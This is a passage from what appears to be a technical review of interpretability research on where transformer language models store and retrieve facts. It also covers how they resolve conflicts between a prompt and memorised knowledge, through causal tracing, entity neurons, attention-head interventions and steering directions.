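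Restoring clean outputs after adding noise gave the expected pattern in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, where early MLPs had the largest effects. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, early attention layers had notably large effects as well. But the next test did not agree. The researchers restored a clean vector and then severed either attention or the MLPs, by giving the chosen component its output from the corrupted run. They did this in the layers where each component's effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the recovery disappeared:

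| Model (Choe and colleagues) | Recovery lost after severing MLPs | Recovery lost after severing attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek model built on Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 84% | about 0% |

By this measure, attention matters least in the two models where restoring it seemed to help so much. Choe and colleagues argue that severing one attention layer is too weak an intervention because the information can take another route. They therefore zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers and counted how many of the subject's top fifty decoded tokens were still related to the subject. Zeroing early attention caused a large drop in this count in the two Qwen-based models. They conclude that early attention contributes more than the MLPs to factual recall in Qwen models.

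That conclusion seems too strong. Severing the MLPs removed over 80% of the recovery in the Qwen-based models too, so the MLPs are necessary there, and the researchers' own results for the wider Qwen family show that both components contribute. Models within a family also differ. Early attention made a large contribution in GPT-2 Large as well, and zeroing it caused a clear drop in Llama 3.2 3B.

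Early attention could also matter without storing any facts. It has to combine the pieces of a name at the name's last token, and if it doesn't, the MLPs receive the wrong input. Zeroing early attention would then remove the related tokens, just as it would if attention stored the facts. Choe and colleagues raise a possible cause, the way Qwen splits names into tokens, but their analysis is only exploratory. Their results do show that a finding about attention and MLPs in GPT-2 XL may not hold in Qwen, even at the same relative depth.

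### Neurons tied to single entities

If early layers mainly identify the subject, some of their components might respond to one particular subject. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for such components among individual MLP neurons. A neuron here is one of the entries that an MLP computes between its two matrices, together with the weights that feed into it and the vector it adds to the residual stream.

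They took 200 well-known people, places and other entities, and put each into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For every neuron, they measured the activation at the end of the name, standardised it against 399 general prompts, and calculated a score:

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + \epsilon}$$

Here $z$ is the standardised activation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron scores highly if it responds to the entity strongly and about equally in all the prompts. The search covered all 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, and the highest-scoring neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities.

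To test whether these neurons affect recall, the researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by a negative number. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a normalised measure of the model's recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test for this kind of selective loss.

Yona and colleagues also activated neurons in questions that did not name the entity. They replaced the name with "X", gave "X" the average vector of many entities, and then set one neuron to the value it has for the missing entity, such as Obama. They used only the 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present. A correct first token was among the top five predictions for 63.3% of these questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron or none. Using five neurons per entity was hardly better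 than using one.

This is surprisingly strong evidence that a single early neuron can give the model access to several facts about a subject, but it doesn't show that the neuron stores those facts or that the model depends on it in normal runs. The neuron could supply a small early signal that starts the computation across several layers that Hochman and colleagues describe. A factor of −3 reverses and triples the neuron's output instead of only removing it, which could disrupt recall even if the model has other ways to identify Obama. The researchers also chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the 63.3% optimistic.

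Some of the neurons are less specific than the name "entity cell" suggests. In the published list, Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan shares one with the Empire of Japan. All four entities passed the suppression test. These neurons may respond partly to the last word of the name, although that can't explain why the neuron for Paris also ranked first for the city's name in other languages. Early candidates appeared in the other six models too, but the results there were weaker, and the effects on recall were much less consistent outside the Qwen family.

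### Noise, replacement and the choice of measure

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the results of causal tracing depend on its settings. They collected 145 pairs of prompts like the ones about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and corrupted the subject in GPT-2 XL either by adding noise or by swapping in the other subject from the pair. With noise, the effect of restoring five neighbouring MLPs had a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak was barely noticeable. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects, depending on how many layers they restored.

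They suspect that noise disturbs the model's mechanisms as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with one of two names. Certain heads normally put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the correct name. Swapping a name preserved this pattern with the roles of the names reversed, but adding noise left average weights of 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

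The effect also depends on how many layers are restored together. Restoring three, five or ten neighbouring MLPs at once gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring them one at a time. Restoring single layers gave a fairly weak peak at layer 15. Since Meng and colleagues also restored several MLPs together, their result applies to a range of layers, not to any single layer.

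Even the importance of the last subject token depends partly on the measure. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects, the total effect at that token was 4.33 times the total at the subject's middle tokens if they measured the probability of the answer, but only 1.22 times if they measured the difference between two logits. When they added noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens mattered more by the second measure. They recommend the logit difference, partly because a probability already near zero cannot fall much further, which hides components that make the answer less likely.

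Meng and colleagues reported that their traces held up under different noise settings, but that doesn't answer an objection to noise itself. A better defence is that swapping subjects may understate the effect. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European monuments, so the swapped run keeps a lot of information that noise would destroy. Zhang and Nanda don't call the results from noise illusory, and they found sharper peaks with swapping in some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J. The lock operation also avoids the problem, since it uses neither noise nor a second subject, and it places the end of the subject's processing even earlier. But it cannot separate the MLPs from attention, so the evidence that MLPs in particular are responsible is more exposed to this criticism than the evidence that the processing happens early.

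### Compensation by later layers

Knockout experiments are based on the assumption that removing an important component will do visible damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that this assumption can fail during factual recall. Using 1,209 prompts and a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, they replaced one layer's attention output at the last token with outputs from other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer added to the logit of the original answer.

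In several examples, when one attention layer lost its contribution, a slightly later attention layer contributed more. Many late MLPs lower the logit of the model's top answer in normal runs, and they lowered it less after the intervention. These effects were strongest at middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost logit. The amount later layers made up matched the loss most closely at layer 23 (a relative depth of 0.72), where the response came almost entirely from the MLPs.

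If a head adds 0.5 to the logit for "Paris" but removing it lowers the final logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect, called self-repair, for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They found it in many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For some words the compensation was much smaller than the loss, and for others it was larger, so removing the head improved the prediction.

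Possibly 30% of the self-repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream slightly, so the normalisation scales everything else up. This raises the remaining logits, including the one for the correct answer, even if no later head or MLP changes its output.

Self-repair makes components look less important than they are, so it is a bigger problem for negative results than for positive ones. The 60% drop that Geva and colleagues found is still a real effect, and might have been larger without compensation. But a head's removal having no effect on "Paris" is poor evidence that the head had no part in retrieving it. Knockouts are still informative because self-repair is usually partial.

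The late MLPs lower the logit of the top answer even when nothing contradicts it. If researchers studying conflicts find that late layers lower the logit of "Paris" after a prompt has mentioned Rome, they should therefore check how much the same layers lower it when the prompt doesn't mention Rome. Otherwise they could mistake a normal part of recall for the suppression of an old answer.

Patrawala and colleagues found partial reversal between neighbouring layers in many newer models, which makes it harder to picture enrichment as a steady accumulation of facts. It also affects knockouts. Zeroing one layer in Llama 3 removes its output and changes the next layer's correction, so the result doesn't measure the first layer alone. The original enrichment results in GPT-2 XL don't have this problem, but repeating them one layer at a time in a newer model would run into it.

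### Different wordings of the same fact

If causal tracing located a stored fact, it should identify about the same layer however the fact is worded. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, tried different wordings in GPT-2 XL while demonstrating a tool for inspecting and editing models. Tracing identified layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Two wordings about the Space Needle in Seattle gave layers 18 and 14.

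Other words in the prompt can also contribute to the answer. In both Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-scoring tokens under the logit lens by layer 2 or 3. Both prompts had the word "downtown" right before the answer. When the researchers moved that word to the beginning of the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared that early, although the trace still pointed to layer 14. They attribute the early appearance to a simple association between "downtown" and "Seattle", which would have little to do with retrieving a fact about the Space Needle.

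These are only a few examples, and Benz and colleagues note that the traces tended towards the same region of the model. The differences are probably due to the weak single-layer peak that Zhang and Nanda found, because if several neighbouring layers have nearly the same effect, a small change in wording can easily change which one has the largest. Averages over 1,000 facts, like those of Meng and colleagues, are less sensitive to such changes. For a single fact, though, an eight-layer range is large. It covers relative depths from 0.25 to 0.42, so the wording determines whether the trace for the Eiffel Tower falls inside the middle third. Anyone comparing the layer where a model retrieves "Paris" with the layer where "Rome" replaces it would need to keep the wording fixed, or average over many wordings, before treating a gap of a few layers as real.

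## Intervening when the prompt contradicts the model's memory

If a prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model's weights still store Paris as its location, and the model has to output one of the two. Probes can detect such a conflict in the middle layers, but the signal they detect may not affect the answer. The experiments below test whether changing attention heads, MLPs or vectors inside the model switches its answer between the one in the prompt and the one in memory.

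### Single heads in a test on capital cities

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts that state a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for the country's capital. The answer "Warsaw" comes from the model's memory, while "London" comes from the prompt. They paired each country with the capitals of all the others, which produced 62,992 prompts.

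They tested GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's training data is public, so they could count how often each country and city appears in it. Pythia 1.4B answered from memory more often when the country or the false capital was common, so a prompt could override the memorised answer more easily with Palikir than with Beijing. Larger models relied on memory more, starting with the most common countries.

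The frequency effect holds for only some newer models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the test on 31 models and found a clear effect of the country's frequency in 17. It disappeared in Qwen3 14B and 32B, but Qwen's training data isn't public, so frequencies had to be estimated from general text, and a poor estimate could hide a real effect. The wording of the question mattered much more. In Qwen3 14B, changing the wording alone moved the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Most of the experiments in this section use only one or two templates, so their results may depend on the wording.

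To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues calculated how much each head favours one city over the other at the last token:

$$\Delta_h = (w_{\text{London}} - w_{\text{Warsaw}}) \cdot W_O^{h} r^{h}$$

Here $r^h$ is the head's result, $W_O^h$ is the head's share of the attention layer's output weights, and the two $w$ vectors come from the model's output matrix. The head favours the prompt's answer when $\Delta_h$ is positive and the answer from memory when it is negative. They chose two of Pythia 1.4B's 384 heads, a "memory head" in layer 15 of 24 and an "in-context head" in layer 19.

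They then multiplied each head's output by a constant. A negative constant for the memory head (−0.7 in the tuning experiments) raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86% and cut the share taken from memory from 43% to 4%. The frequency effect also disappeared. Increasing the share taken from memory was much harder, and amplifying the memory head raised it only to 50%.

One head out of 384 can therefore have a very large effect, but this doesn't make it the place where the model chooses between its two sources. With a negative constant, the head works against the memorised capital, which is a stronger intervention than removing the head. The change also raised the number of answers that began with "The capital of" and the name of the country from 7,961 to 57,440. Most of the new answers copied the prompt's sentence, including the false capital.

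The memory head also seems to specialise in geography. Its weights mainly promote place names, and the same intervention failed on CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains. There, it reduced both kinds of answer. In another sample of prompts, a head in layer 11 had a similar effect. The order of the heads varies between models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the memory head is in layer 35, after the in-context head, which the paper puts in layer 25 in one list and layer 29 in others.

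### Separating recall from copying

The difference $\Delta_h$ can't show whether a head raises one answer or lowers the other. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tracked each answer's logit separately. Its prompts have the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where "Apple" comes from recall and "Google" from copying. The study took 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, using only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. Its main model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11.

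In the early layers, the logit lens showed "Apple" most strongly at the subject, "iPhone", and "Google" most strongly at the word "Google" itself. At the second "iPhone", the first MLP raised the logit of "Apple" from 0.9 to 1.93 on average, even though the false statement came earlier in the prompt. At the last token, both logits rose through the layers, but "Google" began to take the lead after layer 5 and had the higher final logit in 96% of the prompts. Attention contributed more to this lead than the MLPs did.

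Two heads, in layers 10 and 11, provided about 70% of all the support that heads gave to the factual answer. They attend mostly to "Google" and lower its logit, rather than attending to "iPhone" and promoting "Apple". This is overwriting by subtraction, but it weakens the new answer instead of the memorized one. In the Eiffel Tower example, such a head would make "Rome" less likely without directly promoting "Paris".

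To test this, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention from the last token to "Google" by five in these two GPT-2 heads and left all other attention weights unchanged. The share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. Removing the two heads lowered the share from 4.13% to 0.65%. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, the same fivefold increase in three heads in layers 17, 20 and 21 raised the share from 30% to 50%.

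These heads clearly can change the outcome, but they may not be responding to the conflict. Ortu and colleagues note that earlier work found that the two GPT-2 heads suppress copying in general. A head that makes any word from earlier in the prompt less likely would favor "Apple" here without comparing the prompt with memory. The heads are also at different depths in the two models, in the last two layers of GPT-2 but in the middle third of Pythia, at relative depths of 0.53 to 0.66.

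### Heads that change roles

In both studies, a single short sentence contradicts the model's memory. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared such sentences with whole paragraphs that give the same kind of false answer along with invented evidence. They worked mainly with a 26-layer Gemma model and questions about capitals. They removed heads one at a time and measured the change in the probability of the prompt's answer. These are the four heads with the largest effect in the one-sentence conflicts:

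| Head removed (Li and colleagues) | Change with one sentence | Change with a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads reversed their effect. With one sentence, the head in layer 9 worked against the prompt's answer, since removing it made that answer more likely, but with a paragraph it supported the prompt's answer. Li and colleagues conclude that a head can contribute to both memory and context, depending on its input from earlier layers. The labels "memory head" and "context head" therefore describe a head's effect on one type of prompt.

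The way the effect was measured may explain some of the reversal. With a persuasive paragraph in the prompt, the memorised answer had a probability of only 0.03, and removing nearly any layer's attention or MLP made it more likely. When a model is almost certain of one answer, general damage tends to lower that answer's probability. A head could therefore appear to support the prompt only because the model works worse without it. This can't explain the heads in layers 8 and 15, whose removal made the prompt's answer more likely in both cases.

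Interventions on several heads also interfered with each other. With a paragraph in the prompt, the best single intervention raised the probability of the memorised answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and the best three together raised it to 0.24. The best ten together raised it only to 0.14, although each had helped when used alone. A change to a head in layer 8 alters the input to a head in layer 13, which may then behave differently.

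The method they propose, JuICE (Just Run Twice), is a way around this problem:

1. Scale each head up or down on a handful of examples, four in the main experiments, and keep only heads whose effect goes in the desired direction for every type of conflict.
2. Run the model on the new prompt without any change and save the outputs of the chosen heads, typically about five.
3. Run the model again on the same prompt and add a scaled copy of each saved output to the matching head's output.

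The saved outputs come from an undisturbed run, so changing an early head can't alter the corrections JuICE applies to later ones. When a paragraph in the prompt contradicted the model's memory, JuICE raised the rate at which the Gemma model gave the true answer from 0.2% to 73.4%, averaged over six kinds of facts. A version that intervenes in a single run reached 52.7%.

Li and colleagues also show in theory how one head can come to do both jobs. They consider a transformer with two layers and one head per layer, which has to recall facts and also copy a word that followed an earlier trigger. The second head can do both, and it outputs the recalled fact when

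$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to the word to copy and to the subject of the fact. $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it then outputs the copied word and the stored answer. When the inequality goes the other way, the head copies. Removing the first head stops the copying, and the second head then recalls the fact. If a researcher removes both heads because both had supported copying, the recalled answer is lost too.

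In this small model, the same head retrieves the answer and resolves the conflict, so there are no separate layers to find. Large models may work differently, and some of their heads have a stable effect. The heads that JuICE chose using only examples about capitals also worked for book authors, company founders and athletes' sports. Researchers can find such components but have to test them on several types of conflict first.

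### One direction in a middle layer

The best causal evidence for the middle-layer claim comes from Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They gave a model pairs of prompts with the same false passage and question. One prompt included an instruction to use only the passage, and the other an instruction to ignore it. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, on 2,048 examples of this task. They counted a pair as correct only if the model answered both prompts correctly.

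The researchers used activation patching to find the layers at which the instruction takes effect, copying only the attention outputs at the last token. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model from its remembered answer to the passage's answer, or the reverse. When the patch switched the model towards the passage, the passage's answer still had a low probability in the decoded vectors until after layer 24. These middle layers therefore seem to determine which source the model will use, and to do so before the passage's answer arrives.

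They then looked for the smallest part of the vector that carries this choice. They took the residual stream at the last token after layer 16 and trained a single direction, a vector $u$ of length 1, for the following replacement:

$$\tilde{h}_t = (I - uu^{\top})\,h_t + uu^{\top} h_s$$

The vector $h_t$ comes from the run they want to change, and $h_s$ comes from the run with the opposite instruction. The first term is $h_t$ without its component along $u$, and the second is the component of $h_s$ along $u$. They froze the model's weights and trained $u$ so that this replacement makes the model give the answer that the opposite instruction calls for.

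After training, they no longer needed a second run. They left the instruction out of the prompt and, at one token in one layer, set the component along $u$ to 6 to make the model answer from the passage or −6 to make it answer from memory. If the passage places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, 6 should give "Rome" and −6 should give "Paris". The model got both answers right for 83% of the pairs, compared with 95% when the prompt included the instruction.

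It is important to test the direction in other models, because a direction trained to change the output might work only in the model that produced it. The same $u$ worked in the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had not been trained on the task. It gave 73% correct pairs, well above that model's score when the instruction was given in words. It also worked in the base model, the version without instruction training, when the prompt contained ten worked examples. Without examples, the base model got no pairs right, and the direction had relatively little effect on a base model trained on the task.

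Minder and colleagues found directions with the same function in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, but they had to train a new one for each model. A trained direction transferred only between versions of the same model.

In Llama, the layer agrees well with the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose probes best predicted whether the answer would come from the prompt or from memory at layers 16 to 17 of Llama 3 8B. Steering adds causal evidence, because changing the direction changes the answer. But the direction was derived from explicit instructions, and the experiment shows only that later layers respond when someone sets it. Without such instructions, the model might resolve a conflict by other means. The result also doesn't show whether the model sets the direction differently for a famous landmark like the Eiffel Tower than for an obscure bridge.

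Layer 24, at a relative depth of 0.75, also seemed necessary for bringing in either answer. Attention adds most of the remembered answer in layers 13 to 18, with some suppression at layer 24, and adds the passage's answer mainly in layers 24 to 28. The choice of source therefore overlaps with the loading of the remembered answer. If "resolving the conflict" means choosing a source, there is good evidence that it happens in the middle layers. If it means making "Rome" stronger than "Paris" in the residual stream, it happens later. In every model family that Fouilhé and colleagues tested with the logit lens, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network, which fits the later location.

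### Entities in text and in images

Minder and colleagues patched only at the last token, so they couldn't detect a conflict that the model resolves earlier, at the subject's tokens. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) examined those tokens in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, using models that accept both text and images. Their prompts contain a false written statement about a person, building or artwork, followed by a question that either names the same entity or shows a picture of it.

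Most of the models answered from memory more often when the question used a picture instead of a name. The gap was largest when Gemma 3 12B was asked which country a building was in. It answered from memory 2% of the time when given the building's name and 83% of the time when given a picture. Gemma 3 27B had almost no bias of this kind, but larger Qwen and Ministral models still had it. The researchers used three interventions to study the cause in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Ministral 3 8B.

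The first intervention removed five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the entity's tokens. When a picture identified the entity, this moved the models away from the remembered answer. The early MLPs had the largest effect in Qwen and Gemma, while in Ministral the effect was concentrated in layers 9 to 14. When a name identified the entity, removing the MLPs had much less effect, as if they were no longer supplying the remembered fact.

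The second intervention tested whether the false statement had switched them off. The researchers stopped the entity's tokens from attending to the statement from layer 0 up to a cutoff layer, and left the other attention paths open. With names, the models now strongly favoured the answer from memory, even though the last token could still attend to "Rome" in the statement and copy it directly. The effect was often strongest when the cutoff was around the middle layers. When the researchers also restored the MLP outputs from the normal run, most of the shift towards memory disappeared. With pictures, blocking attention made little difference.

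Paraselli and colleagues conclude that attention to the false statement suppresses the MLPs that would normally add the remembered fact. For the Eiffel Tower, this would mean that much of the Paris content never enters the residual stream, so later layers have less of a conflict to resolve. But the MLP outputs from the normal run could also contain the new answer, because the entity's tokens had access to the statement in that run. Restoring these outputs would then bring back "Rome", and the experiment can't distinguish this from the return of the suppression.

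The third intervention was back-patching, which copies vectors from a late layer into an early one. The idea is that a model needs many layers to recognise the building in a picture, and by then the early MLPs have already added what they store about it. The researchers took the vectors at the picture's tokens from layers in the upper half of the model in a run without the false statement and inserted them into the first layer, so that the model could process an already recognised entity from the start. Answers from memory dropped, eventually nearly to the level for names. The drop came early in Gemma and mostly from the later source layers in Ministral.

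At least in text-only models, the false passage probably doesn't completely suppress the remembered answer at the subject's tokens. Minder and colleagues could restore that answer by changing only the last token after layer 16, when the subject's tokens had already processed the false passage. If the passage had removed all trace of Paris by then, there would have been nothing to retrieve. Ortu and colleagues also saw the factual answer grow stronger at the second mention of the subject, although this result comes from the first layer of GPT-2 small, where the logit lens is least reliable.

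### Corrections within a prompt

A prompt can also contradict itself. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) gave a model statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday", followed by a correction to Monday, and then had it complete a sentence confirming the day. Both values come from the prompt, so this isn't a conflict with memory, but it shows what happens to an answer after the text explicitly overrides it.

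In a control prompt, the first sentence gave Thursday as the day of a dinner, so that the word appeared as often as in the test prompt. Compared with this control, the overridden value, "Thursday", still shifted the prediction towards itself in eight of nine models, by 0.6 to 2.3 nats. This multiplies the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" by about 1.8 to 10, though "Monday" could still be the more likely answer. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, whose prediction shifted away from "Thursday".

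Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so a correction can't change the vectors the model has already computed at "Thursday". It can only affect how later tokens use them. Ding blocked attention to find out how the old value reaches the answer. In six models, stopping the answer position from attending to the overridden statement left the old value's pull on the answer intact, but stopping all later positions from attending to it removed the pull. The old value had therefore reached the answer through the tokens in between, including the correction. In the other three models, Llama 3.1 70B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, blocking only the answer position halved or removed the pull.

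These experiments identify token positions, not layers, but a related experiment in the same paper gives some evidence about depth. It uses sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where "the deer" at first looks like the object of "hunted". After reading one, models are more likely to treat a noun in a similar position as an object in the next sentence. Most of this effect comes from the vectors at "the deer". Replacing them only in the upper half of the layers had no effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B, so the abandoned interpretation must reach later tokens in the lower half. Overridden facts may follow a different route, as they do in the six models where intermediate tokens relay them.

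### Layers implicated in context-memory conflicts

The studies place the conflict at different depths partly because they examine different steps. Suppression at the subject's tokens can begin before the middle third of the layers, the choice between prompt and memory at the last token happens within that third, and the heads that favour one answer are often later. All three results have not been found in any single model, so this order is a plausible inference from different models.

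| Finding | Model | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs at a picture's tokens that favour memory (Paraselli and colleagues) | Ministral 3 8B | 9 to 14 | about 0.25 to 0.4 |
| Heads that reverse their effect (Li and colleagues) | Gemma, 26 layers | 9 and 13 | 0.35 and 0.50 |
| Attention outputs that switch the source (Minder and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 to 16 of 32 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
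| Direction that controls the source (Minder and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | after 16 of 32 | 0.50 |
| Layer needed to bring in either answer (Minder and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 24 of 32 | 0.75 |
| Heads that lower the prompt's answer (Ortu and colleagues) | Pythia 6.9B | 17, 20 and 21 of 32 | 0.53 to 0.66 |
| Heads that lower the prompt's answer (Ortu and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | 10 and 11 of 12 | 0.83 and 0.92 |
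| Head that favours memory (Yu and colleagues) | Pythia 1.4B | 15 of 24 | 0.63 |
| Head that favours the prompt (Yu and colleagues) | Pythia 1.4B | 19 of 24 | 0.79 |
| Clear separation of the two answers under the logit lens (Fouilhé and colleagues) | Several families | second half | above 0.5 |
| Later tokens read an abandoned interpretation (Ding) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B | lower half | below 0.5 |

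## Intervening when the weights hold two answers

If a model's weights store both Paris and Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, researchers can't separate the two answers by removing or blocking a sentence in the prompt. This makes an intra-memory conflict harder to study than one between prompt and memory. To work around this, one group of researchers trained models on contradictory biographies of invented people, and another looked for real facts that changed during the years the training data covers. Both groups found the strongest effects in late layers, which seems to count against the middle-layer claim.

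### Biographies with two universities

For *Where Knowledge Collides*, researchers invented 2,000 people and wrote a short biography of each. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography with a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, went to the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The competing names are random strings that start with different tokens, so one predicted token shows which answer the model gives.

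The researchers continued training GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, OPT 2.7B and Qwen3 4B on these biographies. They also trained a clean twin of each model without the contradictory biographies. The conflicted GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, while its clean twin gave the first answer 0.66. When the question about each person was worded five ways, the conflicted GPT-2 XL produced each answer at least once for 49% of the people, and the other conflicted models did so for 65% to 69%. The models had therefore kept both answers, and the wording often determined which one they gave.

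Comparing the conflicted GPT-2 XL with its clean twin shows that the conflicted model's uncertainty rises late. Under the logit lens, entropy measures how widely a layer's prediction is spread over different tokens. Entropy fell similarly in both models until layer 40 of 48, then kept falling towards 0 in the clean twin but rose towards 1 in the conflicted model. The researchers infer that the model forms a prediction early and that the conflict affects it only in the last layers.

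Entropy can't establish this, because it doesn't show which tokens the model assigns high probability. Before layer 40, both models could assign high probability to a token that belongs to neither university. Meanwhile, the two answers could be at the last token in a form the lens can't decode, or still at the tokens of the person's name.

### Patching from a model without the conflict

Ordinary activation patching needs a second prompt with one clear answer, like the one about the Colosseum. Another prompt about Cavalli won't do, since it also brings up both universities. The researchers can use a different person who attended only Ukopnwm, but then the copied vector also contains information about that person. Cross-model activation patching avoids this by copying between the two models:

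1. Run the conflicted model and its clean twin on the same prompt about Cavalli.
2. Keep the case if the conflicted model answers "Ohfgrgr", the university that the twin never saw in his biography.
3. Copy one component's output at the last token from the twin into the conflicted model, and check whether the answer changes to "Ukopnwm".

This works only if matching vectors mean the same thing in both models. For people without contradictory biographies, the two versions of each model always gave the same top answer for Llama, OPT and Qwen. The two versions of GPT-2 XL did so only 86% of the time, so the results for that model are less reliable.

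The researchers patched the attention output of one layer at a time. They also tested real facts from DynamicQA, a dataset of questions with supporting passages. For this test, they altered half of the passages to create contradictions. The table gives the share of answers that changed at the best layer, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model (*Where Knowledge Collides*) | Invented people, patch from another person | Invented people, patch from the twin | Real facts, patch from the twin |
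|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | 23.5% (layer 43) | 21.4% (layer 44) | 14.1% (layer 46) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 16 layers | 72.6% (layer 14) | 61.9% (layer 14) | 42.5% (layer 14) |
| OPT 2.7B, 32 layers | 64.9% (layer 28) | 66.5% (layer 28) | 30.3% (layer 28) |
| Qwen3 4B, 36 layers | 62.6% (layer 33) | 58.6% (layer 35) | 27.4% (layer 33) |

The best layers are all at relative depths of 0.88 to 0.97. Only GPT-2 XL has the low success rate of about 0.2. It has 1,200 heads and seems to spread the relevant computation over more of them. Patching works less well on real facts in every model. One likely reason is that the twin's original training may have included either answer many times, so the twin isn't really clean for those facts.

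The effect of patching also builds up gradually before the best layer. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers measured the gap between the probabilities of the two answers after patching in one or the other. The choice of patch changed this gap by 0.006 at layer 21, 0.020 at layer 30, 0.058 at layer 37 and 0.111 at layer 44. The effect had therefore reached half its maximum by layer 37, before the two models' uncertainty began to differ. This makes it less plausible that the conflict first arises at layer 40.

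### Separate heads for each answer

The researchers got better results when they chose, for each question, the 30 heads from any layer that added most to the logit of one of the answers. A single layer contains about that many heads. Replacing the heads that supported the unwanted answer with their counterparts from the twin changed 68% to 98% of the answers about invented people, depending on the model, and 35% to 61% of those about real facts. JuICE, which here amplified the heads that supported the wanted answer, changed 84% to 99% of the answers about invented people and 48% to 78% of those about real facts.

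This success is partly due to how the heads were selected, since replacing a head that adds a lot to the logit for "Ohfgrgr" will usually make "Ohfgrgr" less likely. The experiment identifies heads that write the answers into the residual stream, but it doesn't show why one answer was stronger than the other.

The researchers learned more by searching for heads that handle conflicts in general. They found between 5 and 27 heads per model that were among the main contributors in at least half of the conflicts. Patching these heads changed only 5% to 52% of the answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of those about real facts. The researchers suggest that different sets of heads supply the two answers and that the stronger signal determines which one the model gives.

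If so, there may be no layer that resolves the conflict. Each head would add its share to the residual stream, and the model's answer would depend on the total. But the researchers intervened only on attention, so they could have missed a role for the MLPs. The late heads may also be passing on an earlier result. If the vectors at Cavalli's name already favour Ohfgrgr by the middle layers, the late heads only have to carry that result to the last token.

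### Outdated office-holders

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied facts that changed over time. From Wikidata, they collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They define parametric temporal conflict as a case where the model prefers the earlier name without a date but the later name with one:

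$$P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q) > P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q) \quad \text{and} \quad P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q, c) > P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q, c)$$

Here $q$ is a question such as "Who is the head of state of France?", and $c$ is a date from the later person's term. Adding $c$ changes the question to "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?". The researchers scored each name by its average log-probability per token.

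They tested four base models: Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their main figures leave out records where the later name remained very unlikely even with a date, since the model may not know that name. Of the remaining records, 4.1% were conflicts in the smallest model and 10.3% in Llama.

When Hossain and colleagues put a short date such as "In 2013:" before the undated question, the models preferred the later name in 61% to 81% of the conflict cases. They conclude that the weights contain the newer fact but the model prefers the older one.

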